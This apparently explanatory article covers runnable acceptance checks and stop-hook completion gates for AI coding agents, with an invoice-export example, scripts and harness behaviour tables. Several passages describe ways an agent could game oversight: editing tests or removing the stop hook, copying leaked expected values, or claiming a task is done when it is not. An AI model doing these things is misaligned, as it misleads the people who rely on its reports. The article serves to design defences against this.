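# Runnable acceptance checks: judging whether an AI agent has finished a task

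## What is a runnable acceptance check?

A runnable acceptance check is a command that tests one requirement of a task and reports the result through its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. By convention, 0 means success and anything else means failure. Programmers have run such commands on their own work for decades. The software that runs an AI agent can also run the checks whenever the agent tries to stop, and send it back to work if any of them fail. Whether the task counts as finished then depends on the exit codes rather than on the agent's own report.

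Most of the examples involve coding agents, because people usually test programs by running a command. The method also works for other tasks that produce something a command can inspect, such as a database record or a converted file.

### How an agent works, and when it stops

A language model by itself produces only text, so it cannot open a file or start a program. An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. The software that runs the tools is called the harness. It also keeps the model's context (the text the model reads before each step) and decides when the session ends. A session is one run of an agent on a task, from the instruction to the accepted stop or the end of the budget. Microsoft (2026), announcing its own harness, describes it as the scaffolding that turns a language model into an agent. Claude Code from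 Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI and Copilot CLI from GitHub are harnesses for programming work.

UT Austin's lecture slides *Coding agent fundamentals* use a small example to separate the layers of software involved in a single step. The model outputs a command to run the tests. The harness checks whether its policy allows the command, then passes it to the operating system, which runs the tests. Two of the sixteen tests fail, the test program exits with code 1, and the harness adds the printed result and the exit code to the model's context. Nothing on the disk changes until the harness runs a tool.

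Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the full cycle for Claude Code. The model receives the instruction and responds with text, tool calls, or both. The harness executes any calls and returns the results, and the model responds again. This repeats until the model produces a response with no tool call. The loop then ends, and the harness delivers the final text. By default, the harness doesn't limit the number of rounds or the cost, but a developer can add either limit.

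The documentation describes a session where a user asks Claude to fix the failing tests for `auth.ts`. Claude runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and runs the tests again; all three pass. It then reports the fix in a sentence with no tool call, which ends the session. The model chose to run the tests again. If it had skipped that run and written the same sentence, the loop would have ended the same way.

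OpenAI's harness stops on the same event. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the loop runs until the model stops issuing tool calls and writes a message to the user, which may be a follow-up question. The end of the loop therefore does not show whether the agent has finished the job or needs help.

GitHub's harness partly marks that difference. According to GitHub's *The agent loop*, the harness emits `session.idle` every time the loop ends, but emits `session.task_complete` only if the model explicitly signals that it considers the task fulfilled. In autopilot mode, which is for unattended work, a loop that ends without this signal triggers an automatic message telling the model to continue until it has completed the task. This probably catches some agents that stop after writing a plan. But the signal is still the model's own declaration, and according to GitHub's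 page, the model decides when to stop.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) claim in *Bounded Loops* that the most widely used agent frameworks treat the agent's report as the outcome, so the software marks the step complete and begins the next one. They are promoting a harness of their own, so some caution is in order, but the vendors' documentation supports this claim for the default case. They also point to an open-source harness that DeepSeek published in August 2026, whose documentation calls completion "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent evaluator to later work. Microsoft's July 2026 announcement likewise listed automatically re-invoking the agent until it meets a completion condition among the opt-in features that the company was not yet releasing. Bhardwaj and colleagues grant that durable-execution platforms, which keep long-running workflows alive through crashes,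 are an exception because they place their completion conditions in program code rather than in a model's output.

The default makes sense for conversation. Someone who asks how a piece of code works reads the answer, and there is no separate task to certify. It makes much less sense for an agent that works unattended for an hour. Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code says, "Claude stops when the work looks done." It adds that without a check the agent can run, looking done is the only signal available, and the user has to find every mistake.

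### Criteria, exit codes and gates

Take a small business that keeps its invoices in a program of its own. It asks an agent to add a command that exports one month's invoices as a CSV file, a plain-text table with one record per line and commas between the values. The business will accept the work on four conditions:

- The file contains every invoice from that month.
- The totals are correct.
- For a month without invoices, the command writes a file that holds the header row and nothing else.
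- The program's existing tests still pass.

Each of these is an acceptance criterion, a written condition that the finished work must meet. An acceptance check is a command that tests such a criterion and reports pass or fail through its exit code. The last criterion is nearly a check already, because the business has a command that runs its tests. Someone must write a command for each of the others, and in doing so decide what "correct" means for tax and rounding.

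When a program ends, the operating system passes a whole number, called an exit code, to the program that started it. Zero means success, and other values can indicate different kinds of failure. For example, the Unix search tool `grep` returns 1 when it finds no matching line and 2 when an error occurs, such as a missing file. The Unix commands `true` and `false` do nothing except exit with 0 and 1. Scripts use the exit code to choose what to run next without interpreting any text.

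Exit codes are useful for judging an agent because a persuasive summary has no effect on them. However, an exit code gives little or no information about why a check failed. A good check therefore also prints what it found, such as the numbers of any missing invoices, so that the agent can use it on its next attempt.

Anthropic defines a check as anything that gives the agent a signal it can read: a test suite, a build, a linter (a program that scans source code for likely errors), a script that compares output with a stored example, or a browser screenshot compared with a design. All but the last normally return an exit code. A screenshot comparison can too, if a program does it. If a model does it instead, its judgement may be useful but falls outside the definition used here.

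An agent may run a check, ignore it or forget it. A completion gate enforces the check. It is the step in a harness that accepts or refuses an agent's attempt to stop, and a harness without one accepts every attempt. In Claude Code, a user can build a gate from a stop hook, a user-defined command that the harness runs when the agent tries to stop and that can send the agent back to work. Like any other test, a gate can wrongly accept defective work or reject correct work.

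Bhardwaj and colleagues require the gate to be independent of the agent. It must read the files themselves rather than the agent's account of them, and its code must be stored where the agent has no permission to write. This independence concerns access rights and does not imply that the agent and gate make unrelated errors. A common arrangement fails this standard. If the invoicing program's tests are in the same folder as its source code, the agent that adds the export command can usually edit the tests too.

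### Older forms of the same idea

In acceptance testing's original form, a customer and supplier agreed in advance on what a product had to do, and the customer accepted delivery once the product did it. Extreme Programming, a software development method that Kent Beck and others created in the late 1990s, applied this practice to individual features. The customer specified acceptance tests for each feature, and the team counted the feature as finished only when those tests passed.

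Beck also popularised test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a test, watches it fail, and then writes just enough code to make it pass. In continuous integration, a server automatically rebuilds the program and runs the tests each time a developer merges a change into the shared code. If a command exits with a nonzero code, the server marks the build as broken, and many teams block the change. A runnable acceptance check is technically the same as a step in one of these builds.

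A runnable acceptance check differs from continuous integration in who decides when work stops. A continuous integration server tests a change after the developer has handed it over. If the build breaks, the developer is still responsible for the change and fixes it later. An agent's session ends when the model stops calling tools, and unless a person or a script restarts it, nobody is working on the task when a later failure appears. To get failures fixed as continuous integration does, the check has to run inside the session, when the agent tries to end it.

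Test-driven development is closer to the agent's situation, since one programmer writes the tests, runs them and decides that the work is done. This works mostly because colleagues review the code and the programmer has to deal with any bugs later. An unattended agent's session may end before either happens.

### The claim, the process and the check

When a session ends, three kinds of evidence can each look like success. The first is stated success, the agent's claim that the task is done. The second is the exit code of the agent's own process, because a harness is a program and returns a number when it ends. The third is the exit code of a check on the work.

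Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a flight-booking agent to show why an agent's claim to have finished is weak evidence. The agent may end by writing that it has booked the flight, but it has done so only if a reservation exists in the airline's database. The guide distinguishes the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, including that claim, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment.

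The exit code of the agent's process is easier to misread because it looks exactly like a test result. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a script runs Claude Code without a user present, it exits with 0 on success and with a nonzero code if the run fails, for example because login credentials are missing or the budget is exhausted. The result message that the harness returns can be misread in the same way. Its value `success` is described as meaning that Claude finished the task normally, but nothing in the default loop checks the task. An agent that writes a faulty export command and then stops still produces `success` and exit code 0. The exit code can also be 0 despite a problem during the run. If the configuration of an external tool server is invalid, Claude Code skips that server, continues and exits normally.

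The names of graders can also mislead. Microsoft's *Grader* documentation describes two automatic graders for agent sessions, `exit-success` and `completed`. The `exit-success` grader passes any session in which the agent produced some output. The `completed` grader also requires the log to contain at least one finished turn and no error events. The documentation accurately presents both as tests of session health. But an agent that replied only that it could not do the task would pass `exit-success`, and the grader would report that the agent had completed successfully.

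A session log contains many more exit codes than these. In the UT Austin slides, one instruction to Codex leads to six further processes, including a text search, a linter and two test runs, each with its own exit status. Most are little help in judging whether the task is complete. A search that exits with 1 may only have found nothing, and a test run that exits with 0 halfway through the session covers the code as it was then, which the agent may have edited since. An acceptance check therefore has to run after the last edit.

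Suppose the new export command in the invoicing task omits every invoice dated the last day of the month. The existing tests pass because none of them covers exports. The agent writes that the feature is complete, and its process exits with 0. A command that compares the invoice numbers in the exported file with those in the database exits with 1. Of these signals, only that command's exit code depends on whether the file is complete.

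An agent's work can also pass every check when the other signals don't indicate success. For example, an agent may finish a correct export command but hit its cost limit before it writes a closing message, so its process exits with a nonzero code and it never claims to have finished. The session can still count as a verified success, which means that the work passed checks the agent did not write and cannot change. A test that the agent wrote for its own export command does not qualify, even if it passes, because the agent chose what to test.

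## How does an exit code keep an agent from ending its session?

A completion gate runs a command when the model sends a response with no tool call, which would otherwise end the session. The command's exit code determines whether the session ends or the command's error output goes back to the model, which then continues working. Claude Code is a good example because Anthropic documents the mechanism in detail, including what happens when the command itself breaks.

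### One refusal, step by step

A user sets up the gate by naming a command in a settings file. This entry makes Claude Code run a script each time the agent tries to stop:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "Stop": [
      { "hooks": [
        { "type": "command", "command": "/srv/checks/march-export.sh" }
      ] }
    ]
  }
}
```

According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the `Stop` event fires when the main agent has finished responding. Claude Code then runs the script and passes it data about the event, including the session ID and the agent's final message. If the script exits with 0 and prints no instructions, the agent stops. If it exits with 2, Claude Code prevents the agent from stopping and gives the model whatever the script wrote to standard error (stderr), the output channel for error messages, as the reason to continue.

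The invoicing task from the previous section needs a check that the exported file contains every invoice from the month. Suppose that someone copied the March invoice numbers from the database into a text file before the session, and that the export puts the invoice number in the first column. The whole check then fits in a short script:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
# Does the March export contain every March invoice?
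list=/srv/checks/march-invoices.txt     # one invoice number per line

cd "$CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR"
exported=$(timeout 60 ./invoices export 2026-03 | tail -n +2 | cut -d, -f1)
missing=$(grep -vxF -e "$exported" "$list")
result=$?

if [ $result -eq 0 ]; then              # grep found missing invoices
  echo "Export check: refused"
  echo "Invoices missing from the March export:" $missing >&2
  exit 2
elif [ $result -eq 1 ] && [ -s "$list" ]; then
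  exit 0                                # nothing is missing
else                                    # the check itself is broken
  echo '{"continue": false, "stopReason": "Export NOT checked: invoice list missing or empty."}'
  exit 0
fi
```

The script runs the new export command, drops the header row and keeps the first column. `grep` then prints every invoice number on the list that is missing from the export. Since `grep` exits with 0 when it finds something to print, a 0 here means invoices are missing. The script converts `grep`'s exit codes into the ones Claude Code expects.

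The faulty export omits every invoice dated 31 March. The agent writes that the feature is complete and calls no tool, so Claude Code fires the `Stop` event and runs the script. The script finds two invoice numbers missing and exits with 2. The model receives the line "Invoices missing from the March export: 1187 1188" and takes another turn. It looks up the two invoices, finds that both are dated 31 March, corrects the comparison in the source code and tries to stop again. Claude Code reruns the script. This time `grep` prints nothing, the script exits with 0, and the session ends.

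A script can also keep the agent from stopping by exiting with code 0 instead of 2 and printing JSON, a structured text format, that contains the decision `block` and a reason. The model receives the reason just as it would receive the error output.

The gate covers only the agent's own attempts to stop. The `Stop` event doesn't fire when the user interrupts the agent. If an error from the model's provider ends the turn, Claude Code fires a different event, `StopFailure`, and ignores the exit code of any hook that runs on it.

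### When the hook itself fails

In Claude Code, only exit code 2 from a stop hook keeps the agent from stopping. Any nonzero exit code conventionally means failure, but Claude Code treats exit code 1 as a fault in the hook and lets the agent stop. Test programs commonly exit with 1 when a test fails, so if a user uses the test command itself as the stop hook, the agent can stop even when tests fail. Anthropic warns about this and tells users to exit with 2 in any hook that enforces a policy. Most checks therefore need a wrapper script that converts their failures into exit code 2.

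| What the stop hook does | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| Exits with 0 and prints no JSON | Accepts the stop |
| Exits with 2 and writes a message to stderr | Refuses the stop and passes on the message |
| Exits with 0 and prints a decision to block, with a reason | Refuses the stop and passes on the reason |
| Exits with 1 or any other code, without valid JSON | Accepts the stop |
| Fails to start, for example because its path is wrong | Accepts the stop |
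| Exceeds its time limit, which is 10 minutes by default | Cancels the hook and accepts the stop |
| Exits with 2, prints nothing to standard output and reports a missing file on stderr | Accepts the stop |

The rule in the last row is easy to trigger by accident. If the agent never created the `invoices` program, the shell writes "No such file or directory" to stderr, and the check correctly exits with 2 because every invoice is missing. Claude Code would treat this as a broken hook and let the agent stop. The rule applies only if standard output is empty, so the script prints "Export check: refused" there. The rule probably exists because some interpreters, including Python, exit with 2 when they can't find the script, and a mistyped path could otherwise block every attempt to stop.

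The time limit on the script can also let defective work through. If the agent's export command hangs, a script that waits for it eventually exceeds the limit, and the work is accepted because of the hang. The `timeout 60` in the script prevents this by ending the export after a minute. `grep` then detects that invoices are missing, and the script blocks the agent from stopping.

For other events, Claude Code has a setting, `onFailure: "block"`, that makes a broken hook block the action, but it has no effect on stop hooks. Anthropic explains that a refusal sends the model back to work, and the model can't repair a hook that won't run. That seems right, since an agent that can't fix the hook would only spend money. But it means that stop hooks fail open, so a broken one accepts every attempt to end the session.

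The script's final branch works around this only when the invoice list is missing or empty. It prints `"continue": false` and a reason. Claude Code then ends the session, still without a check, but shows the user the reason.

The agent may also be able to change the gate. Claude Code normally picks up edits to hooks in settings files automatically, so an agent with permission to edit the project's settings file could remove the hook during the session. An organisation can prevent this by putting the hook in centrally managed settings, because other settings files can't disable hooks defined there. The script and the invoice list need protection too, because the script runs a program that the agent wrote. Claude Code runs hook commands outside its sandbox, the restricted environment that limits what the agent's own commands can reach, so that program could alter both files. The folder `/srv/checks`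 should therefore belong to a different user account.

### Why a gate needs a limit on attempts

Some checks can never pass. If the March list includes a cancelled invoice that the export rightly leaves out, the script rejects correct work every time. An agent without a limit would keep trying until the money ran out or it found a way to satisfy the check without doing the task. Extra attempts also add risk when the check is sound but imperfect. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the chance of wrongly accepting defective work compounds across attempts against the same check.

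One of Claude Code's two protections against endless refusals is a value called `stop_hook_active` in the data that the script receives. It is true if the agent is already continuing because of an earlier refusal. Anthropic recommends checking it, or reading the session's transcript, to avoid refusing forever over a condition that won't change. The simplest approach is to exit with 0 whenever the value is true, but then the gate refuses only once, and the agent's second attempt to stop ends the session whatever state the work is in.

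The other protection is a cap on consecutive refusals. After stop hooks have kept a turn going eight times in a row, Claude Code overrides the next refusal and ends the turn. A user can raise the cap with an environment variable. The count resets whenever the model calls a tool, so the cap mainly stops a model that keeps replying without doing anything. An agent that edits one file between attempts never reaches it.

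A user who wants a real limit on attempts has to add one. The script can count its refusals for the current session in a file that the agent can't edit. After the fifth refusal, for example, it can print `"continue": false` with a message that the export check still fails. The limits on rounds and cost from the previous section can serve as a backup, although they cap the agent's work rather than its attempts to finish.

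### Stop hooks in Codex

OpenAI's Codex also has a `Stop` event, which OpenAI lists among the events that belong to a single turn. Codex loads all the matching hooks it finds in the user's and the project's configuration folders. In *Codex CLI Hooks After GA*, Vaughan (2026) describes a protocol very close to Claude Code's, in which the hook receives the final message and a `stop_hook_active` value, and can make the agent continue by returning the decision `block` with a reason. According to a comment in the source code of lifeloop, a third-party library that produces output for Codex hooks, Codex turns that reason into a follow-up prompt.

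At first, Codex accepted only one refusal in a row. It ignored a second and printed a warning that it was doing so to avoid an infinite loop. A later code change by Andrei Eternal removed this restriction and added `stop_hook_active`. He wrote in his description that stop hooks can now "loop forever if they'd like to". The description is preserved in *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of Codex. If several hooks refuse the same stop, Codex joins their prompts. The code in *stop continuation & stop_hook_active mechanics* also makes Codex ignore a refusal without a prompt, presumably because the model would have nothing to act on.

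The original rule guaranteed that the session would end, but it made the gate weak because an agent only had to try twice. The later rule allows as many corrections as the work needs, and the hook's author must decide when to give up.

### A gate without an exit code

Claude Code also has a gate in which a second model makes the decision. Anthropic's *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* announced the feature, a command called `/goal`. The user types the command and a condition of up to 4,000 characters, such as `/goal all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean`. Claude begins work at once. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes what happens after each turn: Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, by default Anthropic's Haiku. That model returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

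- **Not yet met.** Claude starts another turn, with the reason as guidance.
- **Met.** Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- **Impossible.** Claude Code clears the goal and records it as failed.

This is convenient because nobody has to write a script. It can also handle conditions that are hard to express as a command, such as whether the agent has implemented everything in a design document. The model that decides is also separate from the one that did the work.

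However, the second model can't call tools, so it judges only what appears in the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to choose conditions that Claude's own output can demonstrate, and to state how Claude should prove them, for example "`npm test` exits 0". Claude then runs the tests, and the second model reads the result. The exit code is part of the evidence, but the second model makes the decision. If Claude edits the code after the tests pass, the conversation still contains the passing result for the earlier version, and the second model may not notice that it is out of date. A stop hook that runs the tests itself avoids this problem.

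The limit on attempts works the same way. A user can add "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. Claude reports its progress against the limit, and the second model judges from the conversation whether Claude has reached it. As a mechanical safeguard, Claude Code stops the loop if Claude keeps answering for several turns without using a tool. It then prints a warning and returns control to the user with the goal still set.

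`/goal` treats errors more carefully than an ordinary stop hook. According to Anthropic, an error the user has to fix, such as an exhausted credit balance, clears the goal and shows a warning with the cause. After a temporary fault, such as an overloaded server, recent versions retry up to three times in an interactive session and then pause. Neither kind of error counts as meeting the condition.

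### Worker, gate and budget

Bhardwaj and colleagues give a formal version of the same arrangement, which they call a bounded loop. It has three parts:

- The **worker** is any procedure that can change the files in a workspace and that returns a transcript. In practice it is an agent. It may claim to have finished.
- The **gate** reads the workspace and returns a verdict. It doesn't change the files or read the worker's transcript.
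- The **budget** sets limits before the run starts. The two that matter most are the maximum number of attempts, *m*, and the number of attempts without progress that the harness will tolerate, *w*.

Before the run, the author of the loop also lists the files that the worker must not change. These include the gate's code and its reference data, which in the invoicing example means the script and the list of March invoices. The harness then repeats the following steps:

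1. Run the worker.
2. If any protected file has changed, end the run.
3. Run the gate and add its verdict to a permanent record.
4. If the verdict is a pass, end the run as done.
5. If the gate couldn't judge the work, end the run as an error.
6. If the last *w* attempts made no progress, or the worker has used all *m* attempts, halt.

This procedure gives two guarantees. The first is that the run ends after at most *m* attempts. A counter starts at zero, goes up by one with each attempt and never goes down, so it must reach *m* unless the run ends sooner. This proof assumes that each individual run of the worker and the gate also ends. A check that hangs would break the guarantee, so the check needs its own time limit.

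The rule about progress usually ends a hopeless run much earlier. Progress means a change in the gate's results, such as a shorter list of missing invoices. The worker's account of its efforts doesn't count. If attempt *j* was the last to change those results, the run ends after at most *w* + *j* attempts, or after *m* if that is smaller. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this with a scripted worker, using *m* = 10 and *w* = 3. A worker that never made progress stopped after three attempts, and one that made progress four times stopped after seven. In another test, the worker repaired one faulty record per attempt and finished in as many attempts as there were faulty records, up to ten. With 12 or 16, the run halted after the tenth attempt. These tests confirm the harness's arithmetic but don't measure how well real agents perform.

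Large tasks often consist of several loops, where a failure in a later step can send an earlier step back for repair. Each repair gives the affected steps a fresh set of attempts, so the simple counting argument no longer works. A single limit, *R*, on the number of repair rounds in the whole run solves this. The total number of attempts is then at most (*R* + 1) times the sum of the steps' individual limits. With three steps, five attempts each and two repair rounds, the user can calculate before starting that the run will take at most 3 × 15 = 45 attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that a separate repair limit for each step would not be enough, because two steps could keep sending each other back forever while both of their counters still showed repairs left.

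The second guarantee is that no run ends as done unless the record contains a passing verdict from the gate. Only step 4 can end a run as done, and it depends only on the gate's verdict, which the harness has already written to the record. The harness also stores the worker's transcript, but no step uses it to make a decision. To test the guarantee, Bhardwaj and colleagues describe pairing a worker that always claims to have finished with a gate that never passes the work. The run has to halt without ever ending as done.

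The same is true of the invoicing script. Claude Code sends it the agent's final message, but the script never reads it, so the message's wording can't affect the result. `/goal` would not qualify as a gate under this definition, because the second model reads only the conversation.

DeepSeek's harness, which Bhardwaj and colleagues discuss, checks where a claim of completion came from instead of leaving the claim out. It accepts a declaration that a goal is complete only if the declaration comes with confirmed human input or belongs to the current round of work on the goal. This prevents a stray or outdated declaration from ending the task, but it doesn't test whether the work is finished.

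Someone who wasn't present can check the second guarantee from the record. Each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, a short code calculated from its contents, so if someone changes an entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. No later entry contains a hash of the final entry, which holds the verdict people care about most. Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also recalculate every hash. Users therefore need to store a copy of the final entry's hash somewhere the agent and its operator can't change.

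Neither guarantee shows that the work is correct. If the gate accepts defective work, the run can still end on time with a passing verdict on record.

### Different endings

A bounded loop can end in five ways, and each calls for a different response.

| Ending | What happened | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Done | The gate passed the work | Use the work, as far as the gate deserves trust |
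| Halt | The attempts ran out, or progress stopped | Look at the work, the task and the budget |
| Pause | A person has to approve something first | Ask that person, then continue |
| Error | The gate couldn't judge the work | Repair the gate and run it again |
| Killed | Someone used the emergency stop, or a protected file changed | Find out why before restarting |

Halt and error are the easiest to confuse. In both cases the session ends without a pass, but a halt indicates a problem with the work, and an error indicates one with the checking. Both can have the same immediate cause, such as a garbled file that a check can't read. If the agent produced the file, the work is defective, and the agent should be told so that it can try again. If the file is the reference list, the agent isn't allowed to do anything that would fix it. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the list of protected files to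 settle such cases. The gate may report that it couldn't judge the work only if someone called it incorrectly or if a protected file is missing or unreadable. An empty or garbled file from the agent therefore can't end the run as an error.

They adopted this rule after getting it wrong themselves. Twenty-four of their checks reported an error when the agent's file was empty or malformed. This ended the agent's run, although the check had identified the problem and the agent could have fixed it. The mistake also distorted their measurements. When they tested their gates on 233 deliberately damaged pieces of work, 84 counted as "not judged" and were dropped from the results. Seven of the loops had no judged cases left, yet the rate calculated from the judged cases looked perfect.

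A halt can hide a fault. One of their loops used up every attempt and halted on every run, as the proof requires. It ran out of attempts because the agent's program was returning empty output, but the record didn't show this. Someone reading only the ending would have concluded that the task was too hard for the agent. A useful record therefore needs to include why the loop ended and some trace of what the agent produced.

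An agent can stop because the check passed, because the hook crashed, or because the refusals reached the cap, and Claude Code's stop hooks don't distinguish these cases by themselves. The script can mostly distinguish them if it writes its verdict to a log outside the project each time it runs. A session that ended with no pass in the log needs a closer look. If a person takes over after five refusals, the log should record that too, so that nobody later counts the person's repair as the agent's success.

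## How is a written criterion turned into a command?

A written criterion becomes a check once someone has decided what to run and which result counts as a pass. The second decision is usually harder, because criteria written for people leave out a lot of detail.

### The invoice export in four commands

The stop-hook script in the previous section tested only one of the invoicing business's four criteria, whether invoices were missing. Before anyone can write commands for the other three, the business has to settle some details and put them in the agent's instructions. The program must print the export when the user runs `./invoices export` with a month. The columns must be `number,date,total,customer`, in that order. Each total must include tax, match the amount on the invoice the customer received, and be written with a decimal point and two decimals.

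The directory `/srv/checks` already holds the list of March invoice numbers. Someone at the business adds a file with the number and total of each March invoice, then copies the existing tests into the same directory. The program is written in Python, so `pytest` can run those tests.

```bash
ref=/srv/checks
cd "$CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR"
march() { timeout 60 ./invoices export 2026-03 | tail -n +2; }

# Every March invoice is in the export
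test -s $ref/march-invoices.txt &&
  diff <(sort $ref/march-invoices.txt) <(march | cut -d, -f1 | sort)

# The totals are correct
test -s $ref/march-totals.csv &&
  diff <(sort $ref/march-totals.csv) <(march | cut -d, -f1,3 | sort)

# A month without invoices gives the header row and nothing else
out=$(timeout 60 ./invoices export 2019-01) &&
  test "${out%$'\r'}" = "number,date,total,customer"

# The existing tests still pass
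python -m pytest $ref/tests
```

As before, a stop hook would need a wrapper that runs all four and converts their exit codes for Claude Code.

| Criterion | Expected result | What the command observes | What it leaves unobserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every invoice is there | The two lists of numbers are identical | Invoice numbers in the March export | Other months, dates and customer names |
| The totals are correct | The two lists of numbers and totals are identical | The total of each March invoice | Cases that March lacks, such as a credit note |
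| An empty month gives a header only | The program exits with 0 and prints the header row | Output for January 2019, before the business opened | A month whose invoices were all cancelled, and blank lines after the header, which the shell strips |
| The existing tests pass | `pytest` exits with 0 | Whatever the tests already covered | The new export command |

Writing the commands exposes gaps in the criteria. The earlier script would have accepted an export of the whole database, because that export "contains every invoice from that month". The business surely wants only the March invoices, so this version uses `diff`, which also detects extra and duplicate invoices.

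The totals check depends on where the expected amounts come from. If someone generated them with the program's own tax function, an error in that function would appear on both sides and `diff` would find no difference. Copying them from the invoices customers received avoids this, though the check still can't detect an invoice that was wrong when the business sent it.

A check can reject correct work because of details in the file format. `cut` splits each line at every comma, so the customer's name comes last. If it came before the total, a customer called "Smith, Jones & Co" would push the total into a different column. Some programs put quotation marks around every field, which is valid CSV but would fail both comparisons. A script that reads the file with a CSV parser would accept fields with or without the quotation marks.

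### When the export should be fast

Suppose the business adds that "the export should be fast". No command can test this as it stands, because it doesn't say what to time or how long is too long. After talking to the person who runs the exports, the business might write instead that the export for December 2025, its busiest month, must finish within five seconds on the office server. The check is then one line:

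```bash
timeout 5 ./invoices export 2025-12 > /dev/null
```

If the export takes longer than five seconds, `timeout` stops it and exits with 124. Otherwise it returns the program's own exit code.

This translation leaves out a good deal. An export passes whether it takes 0.2 seconds or 4.9. The check also doesn't measure how the time will grow with the business. If the time grows with the square of the number of invoices, an export that takes four seconds today will take 36 when the business has three times as many invoices. A program that prints nothing and exits with 0 also passes, so the check is useful only alongside the others.

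Timing also varies from run to run, so a good export could fail the check because the server is busy. The script could run the export three times and accept the fastest result, but then it would miss occasional slow runs. The person who runs the exports should decide whether avoiding false failures or catching slow runs matters more.

### Rules for writing checks

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) introduces 105 tasks for testing agents that work in a terminal. The tasks are meant to have depth, defined as the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one result before it can choose the next command. A separate agent wrote the instructions, a reference solution and the checks. Each task has three to six segments, which the harness gives to the tested agent one at a time. Every segment has at least one key step,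 where the usual method goes wrong and the agent can discover this only by running commands.

A test is only as thorough as its checks, since an agent can skip a key step that no check covers. The main rule is therefore to observe the result through the software itself. A check on a web service sends a request and examines the response, and a check on a database runs a query. Neither looks for a particular setting or command, so any correct method passes.

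In one segment, the agent has to make a plugin loadable by version 2.4.9 of `pppd`, a program that manages network connections. Copying the file into the directory for that version succeeds without an error, but that doesn't show that `pppd` can load it from there. The check therefore starts `pppd` with the full path to the plugin and requires the program's message that it has loaded the file. A check that only confirmed the file's existence would have accepted a plugin that didn't load.

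The same rule applies to events. If the task requires the agent to restart a service, the check can compare the service's start time with that of a component the agent did not restart. The agent's own note reporting the restart is not evidence. Huang and colleagues don't allow a task to require an event that leaves no trace in the software, because no later check could confirm it.

A second group of rules concerns what the agent may know. Every path, port, account or other name a check relies on must appear word for word in the instruction. Otherwise, the agent could do the work correctly and still fail because it used a different file name. A typical task includes 83 such names. The instruction must not contain the fix for a key step or any value the agent is supposed to measure. In the invoicing task, the instruction should give the column names but not the March totals, because an agent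 that was given the totals could print them without calculating them.

Error messages can also reveal the expected totals. When a total is wrong, `diff` prints the expected amount next to the exported one. An agent that receives this output can copy the expected amount into its code and pass on the next attempt. It's safer to send back only the affected invoice numbers. Huang and colleagues don't have this problem, because their harness gives the agent no feedback on whether a segment passed and ends the run at the first failure.

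They also require each check to calculate its expected values from the live system when it runs, because a count written into the script last week may be out of date. For the invoicing business, though, this would be risky if the agent can write to the database, since deleting an invoice would remove it from both the export and the expected list. A protected copy is better for data the task shouldn't change, and a live query for things the task leaves open, such as a program's version.

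### A library that does the comparing

Checks written from scratch tend to fail because of differences in spacing or capitalization. Huang and colleagues therefore gave the agent that wrote the checks a fixed library of comparison functions. The agent chooses what to run and what the answer must be, and the library compares the result with that answer. It can compare them as text, numbers, versions, sets or ordered lists, among other types. For example, it treats `5.7.21-log` and `5.7.21` as equal when comparing versions, and it ignores order when comparing sets.

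Several functions also prevent accidental passes. `expect_no_out` passes only if a command exits with 0 and its output contains no line matching a pattern, such as an error message. The exit code matters because a command that crashes immediately prints no matching line either. `expect_fail` is for access that the system must refuse, and it requires both a failure and the right message. An empty expected value normally counts as a failure. This prevents one kind of vacuous check, which is a check that passes when the thing it should examine is missing or empty.

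Each check prints `PASS` or `FAIL` with its name, and a failure includes a reason. The segment passes only if every check passes. It also fails if the script stops before its last line, so it can't pass when a crash has kept some checks from running. Each command can run for up to 120 seconds, and the whole script for up to ten minutes.

If a requirement can reasonably be read in two ways, the checks must accept both. This makes them less likely to reject correct work, but it lets the agent choose the easier reading. A business that wants a particular reading has to specify it in the instruction.

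### Running the checks before the work is done

A check that passes before the work starts can't show that the agent did anything. Huang and colleagues told their agent to write checks that fail both before each segment starts and after someone follows the reference solution but leaves out the key step. To test whether it had done so, they replayed the reference solution for each of the 105 tasks in a fresh container (an isolated copy of the software environment) with one part changed, and recorded whether the relevant checks failed. They didn't count a crashed check script as a failure.

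| What they changed | Which checks should fail | How often they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the checks before the segment's work | That segment's | 601 of 602 (99.8%) |
| Left out the key step | That segment's | 598 of 604 (99.0%) |
| Left out a required event, such as a restart | That segment's | 158 of 165 (95.8%) |
| Skipped the previous segment | The current segment's | 462 of 501 (92.2%) |
| Left out the key step, then did the next segment | The next segment's | 421 of 500 (84.2%) |

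The agent that wrote the checks never saw these results, so it couldn't adjust the checks to improve the results. The figures for skipped segments and for the next segment's checks mainly show how much the segments depend on one another. The result for key steps is the most informative about check quality, because the checks still failed when almost all the work was done.

The 99.8% result for checks run before the work is much weaker evidence than it appears, because nearly any check on a new file fails while the file doesn't exist. In the invoicing task, there is no export command at the start, so every check on the export fails, even one whose comparison is useless. A better trial would use a small program that prints a March export that is correct except for one missing invoice. If the completeness check accepts that export, someone should fix the check before the session.

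The existing tests are an exception, since they should pass both before and after the work. To confirm that they can fail, someone could change the tax rate in a scratch copy of the program and run them there.

The replays also tested only omissions that the checks' author had in mind, because the same agent identified the key steps, marked them in the reference solution and wrote the checks to detect their absence. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that testing a gate against defects chosen by its own author measures only the author's consistency. On that view, the replays show that the agent carried out its plan well, but not how often its checks would catch a mistake it hadn't thought of. They also don't show whether the checks match the instruction. If the agent misunderstood a requirement, its solution and check could share the misunderstanding, and every replay would still come out as expected.

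### Who writes the checks?

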